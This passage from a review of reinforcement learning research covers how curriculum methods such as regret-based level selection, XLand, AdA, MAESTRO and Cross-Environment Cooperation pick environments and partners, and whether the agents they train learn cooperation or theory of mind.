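The algorithm needs to know which situations could arise on which levels, which is often impractical. Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to expose the problem and acknowledge that it had rarely mattered in earlier tests. They expect it to matter more as environments become richer and regret estimates improve.

Scoring levels by learnability doesn't avoid the trap. A student that guesses at random in the T-maze succeeds half the time, which gives the level the highest possible score of 0.25. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Beyond Fixed Tasks* that any scoring rule can stall in a similar way. The same could happen with a playmate who wants either the red bucket or the blue one and gives no clue which. A teacher could keep choosing this playmate forever, although the student would learn more from one who glances at the bucket she wants.

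### Larger spaces of levels and tasks

In most of this work, the task stays the same and only the level changes. ATLAS, a method from Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, lets the teacher choose both. It pairs a grid of rooms and objects with an instruction such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". It represents the instruction as a reward machine, a diagram of stages that specifies what moves the student to the next stage and when the student earns a reward. ATLAS can edit the rooms, the instruction or both. This is a partial step towards changing the reward along with the environment, which the POET paper left for future work.

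Only 2.7% of random pairs of rooms and instructions were solvable. Many made no sense, such as an instruction to open a red door in a room without doors. Students trained on random pairs learned almost nothing, while those trained with level replay and ACCEL, which filled their collections with solvable pairs, did far better. One version of ACCEL began with a single room, one object and a one-step instruction, and still reached strong results through edits alone.

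Furelos-Blanco and colleagues then limited instructions to objects that were in the room, which made 83.4% of pairs solvable. The random teacher caught up, and all methods solved about 92% of the test problems. The regret teachers had therefore helped mainly by filtering out unsolvable pairs. Once the designers did most of that filtering themselves, ordering the curriculum brought no clear further gain.

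*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduces a much larger space of physical tasks, with every level built from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent controls the motors and thrusters and has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching any red ones. Tasks with walking robots, cars, grasping arms and pinball all share this goal. Matthews and colleagues generated tens of millions of tasks and kept 74 separate, hand-made ones for testing.

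Level replay and ACCEL did no better than random choice in Kinetix, so the researchers used Sampling For Learnability. After 5 billion steps, the agent could solve most of the small test levels without having practised them, but it improved only slowly on the largest. General training also helped it learn new tasks. On one level, a car has to reverse away from the goal to get enough speed to jump a gap. An agent that practised only this level for a billion steps never succeeded. The general agent succeeded about 5% of the time on its first encounters and became reliable with a little practice. Matthews and colleagues stress that this happened on only 2 of the 74 levels.

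### What else could a teacher vary?

The teachers in these experiments vary walls, objects, terrain, racetracks, forces, machines and instructions, but the definition of UED doesn't limit them to these. Parker-Holder and colleagues note that free parameters can also change the reward function, the effects of actions and what the agent observes. A co-player with a fixed policy could also be part of the environment, so θ could include what the co-player wants, what she has seen and how long she remembers being mistreated. Researchers have already calculated regret over pairs of environments and partners.

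Someone still has to choose the environment's free parameters. Jiang and colleagues warn that this is difficult to do well, and that a student can't be expected to cope with situations unlike any the parameters can produce. For example, a teacher that can only move walls can't create a dispute between agents, however accurately it estimates regret.

A simple starting point may also be harder to find. ACCEL's mazes grow from an empty room, but in hide-and-seek an empty room gives a hider nowhere to hide. Parker-Holder and colleagues point out that in such games, a level that is easy for agents may need a more complicated design.

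A regret teacher would also need the right reward. Suppose a student earns 0.7 when it shares a bucket with a playmate and could earn 1 by keeping it. The teacher records a regret of 0.3 and treats the sharing as a mistake. If built-in social drives lowered the student's reward when the playmate was disappointed, keeping the bucket might earn only 0.4, and the teacher would record regret when the student refused to share.

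## How social were the generated games of XLand?

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepMind's XLand, a simulated 3D playground that generates games for up to three players, varying both the physical layout and the other players. DeepMind trained an agent on about 700,000 of these games. Some of the games were fully cooperative, some fully competitive, and many a mixture. XLand is therefore a fairer test than mazes or obstacle courses of whether generating more variety also creates social difficulty.

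### Worlds, goals and co-players

A task in XLand combines a world, a goal for each player, and the policies of the learner's co-players:

x = (w, (g₁, …, gₙ), (π₂, …, πₙ)).

Here w is the world at the start of the game, gᵢ is player i's goal, and π₂ to πₙ are the policies of all players except the learner, which is player 1.

A program builds each world by arranging terrain tiles on a grid, connecting the levels with ramps, and scattering cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple and yellow. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object for five seconds. The other "tags" an object or another player, which disappears for three seconds and then returns to where it started. A game lasts two minutes, or 900 time steps.

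Goals in XLand use four physical relations: being near something, being on a floor of a certain colour, seeing something, and holding something. A goal can also require that a relation is false, and it can join several conditions with "and" and "or". For example, a player might have to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or stand near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. The player receives a reward of 1 at every time step when its goal is true, and 0 otherwise. Hide-and-seek needs only the seeing relation. The seeker's goal is see(me, opponent), and the hider's is not(see(opponent, me)).

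Players know their own goals but not each other's. The trained agent doesn't observe its reward either, so it has to judge from what it sees whether it has succeeded.

These few ingredients produce an enormous number of games. A grid of 9 × 9 tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ terrains. The four relations, applied to the objects, players and floors, give 212 basic conditions, such as hold(me, black cube). If each player's goal has three options and each option has three conditions, there are more than 10³⁷ two-player games. But holding the purple sphere and holding the yellow sphere count as different goals in this total, so it is a poor measure of how many different social situations XLand contains.

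### A score for cooperation

Stooke and colleagues wanted games at every point between pure cooperation and pure competition, so they needed a way to measure where a game lies. They list every combination of true and false conditions and count those in which the players earn reward:

cooperativeness = (combinations that reward every player) / (combinations that reward at least one player).

A game's cooperativeness is the number of outcomes that reward both players divided by the number that reward at least one. Its competitiveness is 1 minus its cooperativeness. In one example from the XLand paper, the first player has to hold a yellow sphere, and the second has to be near a yellow pyramid. Each condition can be true or false, so there are four possible outcomes. One rewards nobody, two reward one player each, and one rewards both, so cooperativeness is 1/3 and competitiveness is 2/3.

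Small changes to a goal can shift this score gradually. The table adds two invented versions of the second player, a rival and a helper. The rival's goal is met when it is near the pyramid and the first player is not holding the sphere. The helper's goal is met when it is near the pyramid or the first player is holding the sphere.

| Sphere held by player 1? | Player 2 near pyramid? | Reward to player 1 | Original player 2 | Rival | Helper |
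|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Cooperativeness** | | | **1/3** | **0** | **2/3** |

The rival now has a reason to knock the sphere out of the first player's hands, and the helper has a reason to fetch it for them. A designer could use edits like these to make two partners' goals diverge gradually, as in the imagined sandcastle game.

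The score is a rough guide at best, because it gives every combination the same weight, however easily the players can bring it about. The original example counts as two-thirds competitive, even though the players can ignore each other and both earn the full reward once they have reached their objects. When two players have identical goals, cooperativeness is 1 whether they need each other's help or one of them could achieve those goals alone.

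The score also leaves out most of what makes a dispute social. It would be the same if the second player had promised to leave the sphere alone in exchange for help with the pyramid and then took the sphere anyway, or if the first player wrongly believed that the sphere was still behind the ramp where it had left it. The score depends only on the players' goals, not on what they believe or how they have treated each other. An XLand goal can't refer to beliefs or past treatment either, because it depends only on the physical state of the world at that moment.

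Randomly generated goals in XLand rarely put players in conflict, and fully competitive games almost never appeared. To create more competitive games, the researchers used a program that started with random goals and edited them step by step towards a chosen level of competitiveness. It could add a condition, reverse one, or copy part of one player's goal into the other's.

### Choosing games for the learner

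Most generated games were too hard or too easy for the agent at any given moment. To filter them, the training system had the agent play each proposed game ten times, and had a second program that acted at random do the same. The agent trained on the game only if it passed three tests:

1. The agent seldom got a high score, so the game was not too easy.
2. The agent usually beat the random program by some margin, so the game was not too hard.
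3. The random program scored poorly, so the reward depended on skill.

For example, the filter could be set to reject a game if the agent scored over 450 out of 900 in any of ten attempts. It works much like POET's rule for admitting obstacle courses, except that the thresholds change during training.

The researchers used population-based training to adjust the thresholds. Several agents learned at the same time, each with its own thresholds and learning rate. The system periodically compared their results on a separate set of games. If one agent did at least as well as another at three levels of the results and clearly better overall, a copy of it replaced the other. The system then slightly changed some of the copy's settings.

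Comparing agents across so many games was difficult because some games offer far more reward than others. Stooke and colleagues divided each score by an estimate of the best score their agents so far could achieve. They then looked at each agent's weaker results as well as its typical ones, because an average could have hidden complete failure on a small group of games. For instance, a 10th-percentile score of 50% means the agent reached at least half of the reference score on 90% of the goals.

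The process ran for five generations. At first, the only co-players were an agent that stood still and one that acted at random. The best agent from each generation then joined the co-players, and the next generation began by imitating it. Agents in the first two generations earned reward for reaching a goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again. This taught them to explore, because changing the world no longer risked a reward they already had.

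The agent earned at least some reward in 91% of the test games after two generations and in 95% by the fifth. The quality of its play improved much more. Its 10th-percentile score rose from 23% to 82% of the reference score, and its median rose from 79% to 112%. When the researchers removed the filter from a setup like the third generation's, performance fell by about 65%.

Humans could not have earned any reward in the remaining 5% of games either. A physics bug made one of them impossible. The others required the agent to make a co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. Stooke and colleagues reasonably set these games aside, but a child who wants someone else to hold a bucket can ask, point or offer a swap. XLand's players couldn't talk, and their co-players had no reason to do them a favour.

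### The drift towards competition

From the third generation onwards, the games that passed the filter became more competitive, their co-players became stronger on average, and they offered fewer ways to earn reward. The agent also had to change more things about the world before it earned any reward. The filter did not refer to competition, so these changes came entirely from how well the agent was doing.

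The researchers describe the drift but don't test what caused it. One plausible explanation is that the filter rejects games in which the agent scores well. Two skilled players with the same goal soon reach it and then collect reward for the rest of the two minutes, so the filter rejects their game as too easy. In a fully competitive game, only one of two players can earn reward at a time, so two equally good players average no more than 450 points each, however skilled they become, and the filter is less likely to reject the game.

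Scoring games by learnability would probably favour rivals too. Evenly matched opponents each win about half their games, which gives the highest possible score, while partners who have learned to cooperate succeed almost every time and score close to zero. Those partners may still come into conflict over something new if they keep playing together, but a filter based only on one player's success would already have replaced the partner with a rival.

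XLand's designers included cooperative games, but its filter still shifted the curriculum towards harder competition. A general-purpose curriculum may therefore not supply social challenges by itself. To keep cooperation in the curriculum, a designer would have to reserve a share for cooperative games or find a way to make them harder as the partners improve.

### How the agents treated one another

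Stooke and colleagues tested whether training changed how the agents behaved towards other players. They saved 13 copies of the final generation's agent at regular intervals during training and had every copy play itself and every other copy in three games. The agent had trained only against agents from earlier generations, never against these copies.

Copies of the agent saved later in training were better at both hiding and seeking, although hide-and-seek was not one of their training games. For a while, newer copies kept replacing the best hider while the best seeker stayed the same, and this pattern then reversed several times. This looks like the arms race in the original hide-and-seek experiment, but the copies had not been adapting to one another. The researchers suspect that the agent learned the skills from other games, since many of its training games rewarded it for seeing a player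 who was busy with something else.

The next game tested whether agents would avoid a needless conflict. One player could earn reward by putting either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor. The other needed the yellow sphere on a grey floor. Both spheres were equally far away, so the only reason to choose the purple one was to stay out of the other player's way. Later copies chose the purple sphere more often than early copies did, even though this didn't necessarily bring them more reward on average. Early copies earned less and less as they faced better-trained opponents.

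This may be a first sign of consideration for others, but there are simpler explanations. An agent might have learned to go for whichever object nobody else is approaching, which is useful whenever agents compete for objects. The disputed sphere was also yellow in the researchers' definition of the game, and they don't report swapping the colours, so a growing preference for purple could explain the same behaviour.

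The third game was a version of Chicken, a social dilemma in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate. Its payoffs, with the row player's first, are:

| | Cooperate | Dominate |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Dominate** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

In XLand, a player cooperates by making a yellow pyramid visible to the other player, and dominates by seeing the pyramid while the other player can't. Both options also require certain other objects to be visible to or hidden from each other. The players can't both dominate at once, since each would have to see the pyramid while blocking the other's view.

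When the agent played against a copy of itself, it cooperated more as training went on. It was more likely to dominate copies from very early in training. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation works only if both players are capable of it, so it may be harder to cooperate with a less skilled partner.

The agents were therefore responding to the other player's ability, but the result doesn't show that they cared about the other player. Stronger children often hold back in play-fights to keep the game going. An XLand agent had no reason to, since it would not remember its partner after the game. The incentive to dominate was also weaker than it looks in the table, because a player with a payoff of 2 had two ways of meeting its goal but could still earn only 1 point per time step.

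### Did the games require theory of mind?

Stooke and colleagues list theory of mind among the abilities that XLand demands, along with navigation, memory and logical reasoning. The claim has some merit, because co-players' goals are hidden and a player that can work out what another wants has an advantage. If you see someone heading for the yellow sphere, you can take the purple one, or get to the yellow one first. Inferring a goal in this way resembles diverse desires, the earliest step on the children's theory-of-mind scale.

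A goal in XLand can also depend on what another player sees, as in the game of Chicken, but not on what that player believes. If an opponent sees a yellow pyramid behind a ramp and walks away, and the agent then moves the pyramid, a four- or five-year-old would usually understand that the opponent still expects to find it behind the ramp. No XLand goal can refer to that expectation, because see(opponent, yellow pyramid) is true only while the pyramid is in the opponent's field of view.

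An agent might still find it useful to track false beliefs, even if its goal never mentions them. For example, it could move a sphere while its rival was looking the other way. But, as with the feint in hide-and-seek, a habit might work just as well, and the behaviour the researchers describe sounds more like a habit. The agent often sought out the other player to see what it was doing, whatever that player's goal was. It also tagged players who were holding an object it needed, regardless of what they intended to do with it, whereas an agent that understood intentions would have spared a player who was bringing it the object.

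The researchers also wrote 42 test games by hand. None of them tests false beliefs, but a few require the agent to influence another player. In one, the co-player follows the agent, and the agent earns reward when the co-player steps on a particular floor. The agent only has to walk onto that floor, but it never discovered this. It could have learned the co-player's goal only by experimenting with how the co-player reacted. The researchers concluded that the agent lacked the theory of mind to steer the co-player.

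The agent earned nothing in six of the 42 games, three of which required it to lead or herd another player. It did earn reward in games where it had to hinder another player, for example by tagging a player to stop it from holding objects, or by pushing a rival off the top of a hill.

After half an hour of extra training on an easy version of the game in which a co-player follows it, the agent succeeded consistently. It may have learned how the co-player behaves, or only that walking to a certain floor earns reward. Changing the co-player's behaviour would help to tell these apart. If the co-player ran away instead of following, an agent that understood how it behaves would approach from the other side and chase it onto the floor.

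XLand's games had two of the five features of the social challenges children face, because the filter graded the games and adjusted them to the learner. Hidden goals partly provided a third. But nobody enforced norms, and no relationship lasted longer than two minutes. Every co-player was like the stranger in the playground example, so the difficulty was physical and strategic.

### XLand 2.0 and the Adaptive Agent

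Two years later, DeepMind gave its agents a longer memory. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained AdA (Adaptive Agent) in a new version of XLand with over 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. AdA gets several trials at the same task. The world resets after each trial, but AdA remembers what happened, so it can learn how a game works within minutes without further training of its neural network.

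XLand 2.0 adds "production rules". When a rule's condition is met, the objects involved disappear and others take their place. For example, a yellow sphere might turn into a purple cube when it comes near a black cube. The game can hide all or part of a rule, so the player may have to work it out. Some rules are dead ends that destroy objects the player needs.

In a test called Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA has to hold a black cube, but the world doesn't contain one. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the ingredients. AdA tries different combinations in its first trials. Once it finds the right one, it goes straight to the objects it needs and gets faster with each trial.

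Bauer and colleagues compared AdA with 100 people on 30 tasks like this. AdA's median score improved over the trials about as quickly as theirs. People did better on some tasks, such as one that required using an object to push two others together, and AdA did better on some that needed precise control. The human players also reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. None of the 30 tasks included another player, so the comparison doesn't show whether AdA could learn about other players.

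As before, choosing the right tasks mattered a great deal. Bauer and colleagues tried an extended version of the XLand filter and prioritised level replay. Both worked far better than choosing tasks at random, and level replay worked best. With both methods, the tasks became more complex over time, although neither selected for complexity.

AdA's training also changed level replay to score only the last trial. A large error there suggests that AdA has something left to learn, while one in the first trial may just mean that it is still exploring. This would be useful in a social curriculum too, because scoring only a newcomer's last few games would give its partners time to get used to it.

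### Partners who always want the same thing

The rules of XLand 2.0 were richer than those of the original, but the players' goals were simpler. Each goal was a single relation or its negation, with no "and" or "or". Two-player games were always fully cooperative, with the same goal for both players. Bauer and colleagues chose such games because they are hard to coordinate in. There are often several good ways to divide the work, and the partners have to settle on the same one without talking.

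AdA trained on an equal mixture of one-player and two-player tasks. Its partners were a program that acted at random and earlier versions of AdA, with a new version added every 500 million training steps. Pairs of AdA agents improved with more trials on almost 90% of the tasks in new two-player games.

In one of the hardest-looking games, an opaque wall separates two players, who have to pass three objects over it in a specific order. The rules are hidden from them. Given more trials, and with a shared reward as their only incentive, the pair found a solution and then made it faster by dividing up the work.

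The researchers also tested pairs on 216 tasks that a single player could solve. Two copies of AdA scored much higher than one AdA with a partner that acted at random. This suggests the copies were dividing the work, but the random partner may have made AdA score lower than it would have alone, by getting in the way or triggering a rule that destroyed something useful. When paired with itself, AdA also had the easiest possible partner to predict, since both copies had learned the same habits.

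Some other test games look a little more like family life. In Lemon Eater, both players earn reward when the first player destroys yellow spheres by running into them, so the second player's job is to bring the spheres over. In another version, all the spheres start purple and only the second player can turn them yellow, so in effect it has to prepare the food before its partner can eat.

Another game gives one player all the rules and hides them from the other, who could learn them by watching the first. This resembles the knowledge-access step in children's theory of mind. Many of the training games were also unequal in this way, since the generator chose separately which rules to hide from each player. But the paper shows detailed results only for the wall game and a game about irreversible rules, so it remains unclear how much the agents learned from watching each other.

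AdA could learn from a different kind of demonstration, in which an expert agent controlled AdA's body during the first trial while AdA observed from its own first-person view. On the typical task, AdA then did better than it did without the demonstration, although it couldn't reproduce everything it had seen. Demonstrations by people helped on some simple tasks, such as finding a pyramid on top of a plateau, but not on tasks that AdA's training hadn't prepared it for. A child who copies her older sister has a harder problem, because she has to work out what her sister is doing from the outside and then translate it into her own movements.

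Neither version of XLand combined conflicts of interest with memory of past encounters, and a grudge or a broken promise requires both. In the original, players could have conflicting goals, but they met for a single game and then forgot each other. In XLand 2.0, partners remembered earlier trials but always shared the same goal, so they had little to hold against each other. A simple way to combine the two would be to repeat the original XLand's game of Chicken for 13 trials with the same partner. An agent could then cooperate, get exploited and decide what to do in the next trial.

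### What came after XLand

DeepMind's two papers showed how to generate tasks on a huge scale, but their method needed a huge amount of computing. The one-player version of AdA took about five weeks to train on 64 of Google's specialised chips. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) made the approach practical for smaller groups by replacing the 3D world with a simple grid. The free software comes with millions of ready-made tasks of varying difficulty, and its example agents can take millions of steps per second during training. It is meant for research like AdA's, on agents that learn how to adapt to new tasks.

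The later Kinetix project's tasks were all physical puzzles. This makes sense, because a program can easily create a new arrangement of walls or wheels and check whether an agent succeeds, but creating a new conflict between agents is harder.

Bauer and colleagues found that larger neural networks kept improving performance when agents trained in varied terrain, but in a single empty room they helped only up to a point, after which performance got worse. They suggest that worlds containing many agents may therefore be especially valuable, since their complexity has no obvious limit. But AdA's partners shared its goal, so they could add only the complexity of working together. OpenSocialJax, a more recent set of environments, starts from social dilemmas instead.

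## Does selecting partners along with environments teach cooperation?

A teacher program that picks the arena and the opponent separately can miss the combinations that would help the learner most, because an opponent's difficulty depends on the arena. In laser tag, a player who charges straight at you is hardest to handle in an empty room, where you have nothing to hide behind, while one who lies in wait is hardest in a maze of corridors.

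Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, illustrate this with a made-up table of a learner's regret:

| | Arena 1 | Arena 2 | Arena 3 | Arena 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | **0.6** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| **Average** | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

Opponent C has the highest average regret of the three opponents, and arena 3 has the highest of the four arenas. A teacher that chose the opponent and arena separately would pair these two, for a regret of 0.4. But the learner has more to gain from facing opponent A in arena 1, where its regret is 0.6. This pairing doesn't stand out in the averages because the learner copes well with the other opponents in arena 1, and with A in most other arenas.

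### A store of environments for each opponent

MAESTRO, the algorithm that Samvelyan and colleagues built to find such pairs, extends unsupervised environment design to games with several players. The teacher now chooses both the environment's free parameters θ and the co-player's policy π′. If V_θ(π, π′) is the return that the student's policy π can expect in environment θ with that co-player, the student's aim is to solve

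min over π of max over θ and π′ of [V_θ(π*, π′) − V_θ(π, π′)],

where π* is the best policy for that environment and co-player. The definition covers cooperative games as well as competitive ones.

A co-player that keeps learning makes these scores unreliable, as in the imagined sandcastle game. MAESTRO avoids this by freezing its co-players. At regular intervals, it saves a copy of the student, which never learns again and joins a population of past selves. Each past self has its own store of up to 1,000 environments. Training then repeats three steps:

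1. The algorithm picks a co-player, usually the one whose store contains the environment with the highest estimated regret. The others keep a small chance. With ten past selves and the settings from the experiments, the favourite would get 91% of the games and the others 1% each.
2. About half the time, the student plays this co-player in an environment from the co-player's store, and learns from the game.
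3. Otherwise, the two play in a new random environment. The student doesn't learn from this game, but the algorithm estimates its regret and stores the environment if the estimate is high enough.

The theoretical guarantee applies to two-player zero-sum games when training reaches an equilibrium. The student then plays as well as it can against opponents who know the environment in advance, while it knows only what it can see. If both players can see everything, the student's policy is part of a Nash equilibrium in every environment the teacher uses. As with PAIRED, nobody has proved that training reaches an equilibrium.

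Samvelyan and colleagues compared MAESTRO with six other methods on laser tag and a two-car race. The six methods combined two ways of choosing environments with three ways of choosing opponents. Agents from each pair of methods played each other in 6,500 games of laser tag across 13 human-designed arenas, and in 2,625 races on 21 Formula One circuits. MAESTRO's agents did best in both tournaments. They also beat specialists that had trained for just as long on a single test arena or circuit, although MAESTRO's agents had never seen it. When the researchers had MAESTRO choose co-players at random or by win rate, its laser tag agents were weaker.

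The choice of arenas also changed during training. At first MAESTRO favoured larger grids, which were harder to navigate. Once better opponents had joined the population, it moved to small grids with many walls, where the players soon ran into each other. Contact in laser tag is hostile, but this shows that a regret teacher can come to favour contact between agents without being designed to, at least when the co-player is what makes the game hard.

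Both test games were competitive, and Samvelyan and colleagues left cooperation to future work. The co-players were also frozen past versions of the learner, so they couldn't adjust to it over many games or remember from one game to the next how it had treated them.

### Why self-play produces private conventions

Self-play suits competition better than cooperation. Competing agents keep forcing each other to adapt, but a cooperative game may have several equally good solutions. Once a pair has settled on one, neither agent gains by changing alone, so they stop exploring and end up with a convention that only they share.

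*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) uses a very small game to show how agents trained in separate pairs can fail to coordinate with each other. A red and a blue agent start on opposite sides of a grid and earn reward when they stand on different green squares. One pair might learn that red goes up and blue goes down, and another pair might learn the reverse. If red from the first pair then meets blue from the second, both go up and neither earns anything.

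Zero-shot coordination is the ability to cooperate with a partner without practising together first. Researchers usually measure it by "cross-play", training several agents separately and then pairing them up. The difference between an agent's score with its own partner and its score with strangers shows how much it depends on conventions that only the original pair shares.

The usual remedy is to train with diverse partners. In Fictitious Co-Play, researchers train a population of agents by self-play, keep early and late versions of each, and train a final agent with all of them so that it can't rely on any one convention. But the method needs a new population for every new environment, and the final agent may still cooperate well only in the environment it trained in.

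### One partner in many kitchens

Most of this research uses Overcooked, a cooking game that *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) adapted from a commercial video game. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns each of them 20 points. Some of the five standard kitchens have narrow paths where the cooks block each other, and in one a counter divides the room, so the cooks have to pass things across it.

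Jha and colleagues asked whether one partner in many kitchens might teach an agent more about cooperation than many partners in one kitchen. In their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), an agent plays only with itself, but in a new kitchen each time. Their generator can produce about 10¹⁷ usable kitchens. It takes the walls of a standard kitchen, moves the pots, onions, dishes and serving hatches, and sometimes rotates the result. They excluded the five standard kitchens from CEC's training.

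In the game with the green squares, CEC agents scored 0.931 with strangers on a layout they had never practised, while an agent that always responded perfectly would have scored 0.955. In a harder version, where agents could see only the squares around them, CEC scored 0.74 with strangers on new layouts, compared with 0.61 for the population method and 0.03 for ordinary self-play.

In Overcooked, every method had 3 billion training steps. In the five standard kitchens, CEC agents worked better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained in those kitchens did. In 100 newly generated kitchens, agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play earned nothing, as did agents trained by E3T, a leading single-kitchen method that makes the training partner act partly at random and teaches the agent to predict its partner's actions.

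Training in different rooms helps an agent work with new partners, probably because many private conventions depend on the room. In one standard kitchen, one self-play agent had learned to circle the central counter clockwise and another anticlockwise, so they struggled to work together. A CEC agent could work with either. An agent that cooks in a different room every time can't rely on a fixed route, so it has to learn to look for the pot and the onions.

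Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people to cook with the agents, 40 in each of the two hardest standard kitchens. With human partners, CEC agents scored higher than agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T agents, which had trained in those kitchens. People still rated the CEC agents as the most adaptable and least frustrating partners, and CEC agents bumped into people least often. They tended to get out of the way even when this lost them points, and adapting to people who played badly may have lowered their score further.

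These results show that variety in the environment can replace some variety in partners, but the new kitchens differed little from the standard ones and had the same walls. When Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues retrained CEC agents and tested them in 32 kitchens with other floor plans, the agents averaged 0.46 points, or less than one soup in forty games.

When Jha and colleagues combined CEC with E3T's partly random partner, the score with strangers in the standard kitchens fell from about 131 to 28. This doesn't show that varying both environments and partners is a mistake, because the combined agents learned much more slowly, reaching only half of CEC's training reward in the same time. The researchers suspect that these agents needed larger networks and longer training.

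### When a teacher designs the kitchens

CEC picks its kitchens at random. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) tested whether unsupervised environment design methods could do better by choosing kitchens to suit the learner. The teacher algorithms had to place the walls, pots, onions, dishes and serving hatches without using the standard floor plans. The learners practised by self-play.

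Agents trained in generated kitchens did badly in the five standard kitchens. Those trained with the best method, a version of PAIRED, averaged 13 points, while agents that had trained in the standard kitchens averaged 217. The PAIRED agents delivered at least two soups in only 14.6% of their games. Agents trained in random kitchens averaged 4 points, and those trained with level replay or ACCEL averaged less than 1, although both methods had beaten PAIRED in mazes.

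Random generation is less likely to produce a useful kitchen than a useful maze. The cooks must be able to reach every item, and the items should be close enough together for a beginner to deliver a soup by luck. About a quarter of the random kitchens were impossible, and many others required long walks. PAIRED's teacher learns to build kitchens instead of relying on random generation, which probably explains its small advantage. Mead and colleagues found something similar in mazes with a key and a locked door.

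PAIRED's agents were no better prepared for unfamiliar partners. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested them with such partners in the standard kitchens, the agents often did only slightly better than one that acted at random. The researchers left MAESTRO out of the comparison because its method of choosing opponents isn't easy to adapt to cooperation.

### Return or regret?

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) adapts MAESTRO to cooperation. Its method keeps the frozen past selves and the separate stores, but ranks each pair of kitchen and partner by the learner's return instead of its regret, so the learner practises most with the pairs where its return was lowest. The researchers argue that regret measures the return lost through a poor decision and is a poor measure of how well two agents work together.

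The researchers trained agents on 6,000 small kitchens, using a path-finding program to check that the cooks could reach everything. Twenty people then played with the agents in five new kitchens. The return method scored higher than MAESTRO, level replay and random choice in every kitchen except the hardest. The participants also preferred its agents overall. When the researchers paired agents from different methods with one another, MAESTRO and level replay did worse than random choice.

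This is good evidence against the regret methods as You and colleagues ran them, but not against regret itself. Regret with a given partner is how much more the pair could have earned if the learner had played better, which seems like a suitable signal for teaching cooperation. The problem is more likely how regret was estimated. Both methods used positive value loss, which Rutherford and colleagues had found often favoured levels that a robot had already mastered. MAESTRO's stores also filled up with easy kitchens as training went on.

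Choosing the lowest return has the weakness of the adversarial teacher, which always picked the impossible maze. Three invented pairs show how a partner can cause the same problem:

| Kitchen and partner | Best possible return | Learner's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided kitchen, partner who never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring-shaped kitchen, partner who only goes anticlockwise | 200 | 60 | 140 |
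| Open kitchen, skilled partner | 260 | 240 | 20 |

A teacher that selects for the lowest return picks the first pair, which can teach the learner nothing. A teacher that uses the true regret picks the second, but one that uses a poor estimate of regret may pick the third. The path-finding check doesn't solve this, because a kitchen can be usable and still be hopeless with a particular partner. You et al. acknowledge that their method picks pairs that are too hard to learn from, and they plan to look for a score that favours learnable ones. They also note that an agent's past selves are too similar to teach it a wide range of strategies.

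### Partners made to order

*Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that addresses both problems. The method creates each partner by mixing the learner's current policy with random behaviour biased towards certain actions, so it doesn't need a population of partners. For example, a partner might act like the learner most of the time and otherwise tend to move left.

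The method then scores each partner by how much the learner's results with it vary. If each game ends in either success or failure, this variance is p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate with that partner. This is the learnability score from the previous work on mazes and robots. If a generator is available, the method can choose the partner and the environment together.

The method performed well compared with methods with and without populations in three sets of tests, including the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge. In a study with people, its agents earned higher returns than those of any other method tested, and people found them more adaptable, more human-like and less frustrating. So choosing partners by learnability can produce better teammates. Unlike CEC's result, this one included higher scores as well as better ratings.

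Outside the kitchen, agents have also begun to cope with new partners and new places. *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments* (2026) describes teams of drones and four-legged robots that chase a target together. The policies worked on real robots with unfamiliar teammates in unfamiliar surroundings, without further training.

The generated partners still behave in a narrow range of ways. Mixing in random behaviour makes a partner clumsy or distracted, but it doesn't give the partner a plan that the learner has to infer. The cooks in Overcooked also share every reward, so the learner never has to work out what its partner wants.

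### Good habits or an understanding of the partner?

An agent may cooperate better with unfamiliar partners because it has learned habits that suit almost anyone, such as giving way in a narrow passage, waiting for a free pot or doing whichever job nobody else is doing. Or it may work out what a particular partner knows and intends. Scores in Overcooked can't show which explanation is right, and *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) notes a wider concern that the standard tests don't separate coordination from other difficulties.

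Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, illustrate the problem with a guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights up a numbered bulb. The number is always odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can always guess the animal from the bulb. Agents trained by self-play still fail with a new partner, because each Bob has only seen the few bulbs that his own Alice lights. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner because he had become familiar with the bulbs, and he didn't need to understand Alice to do so.

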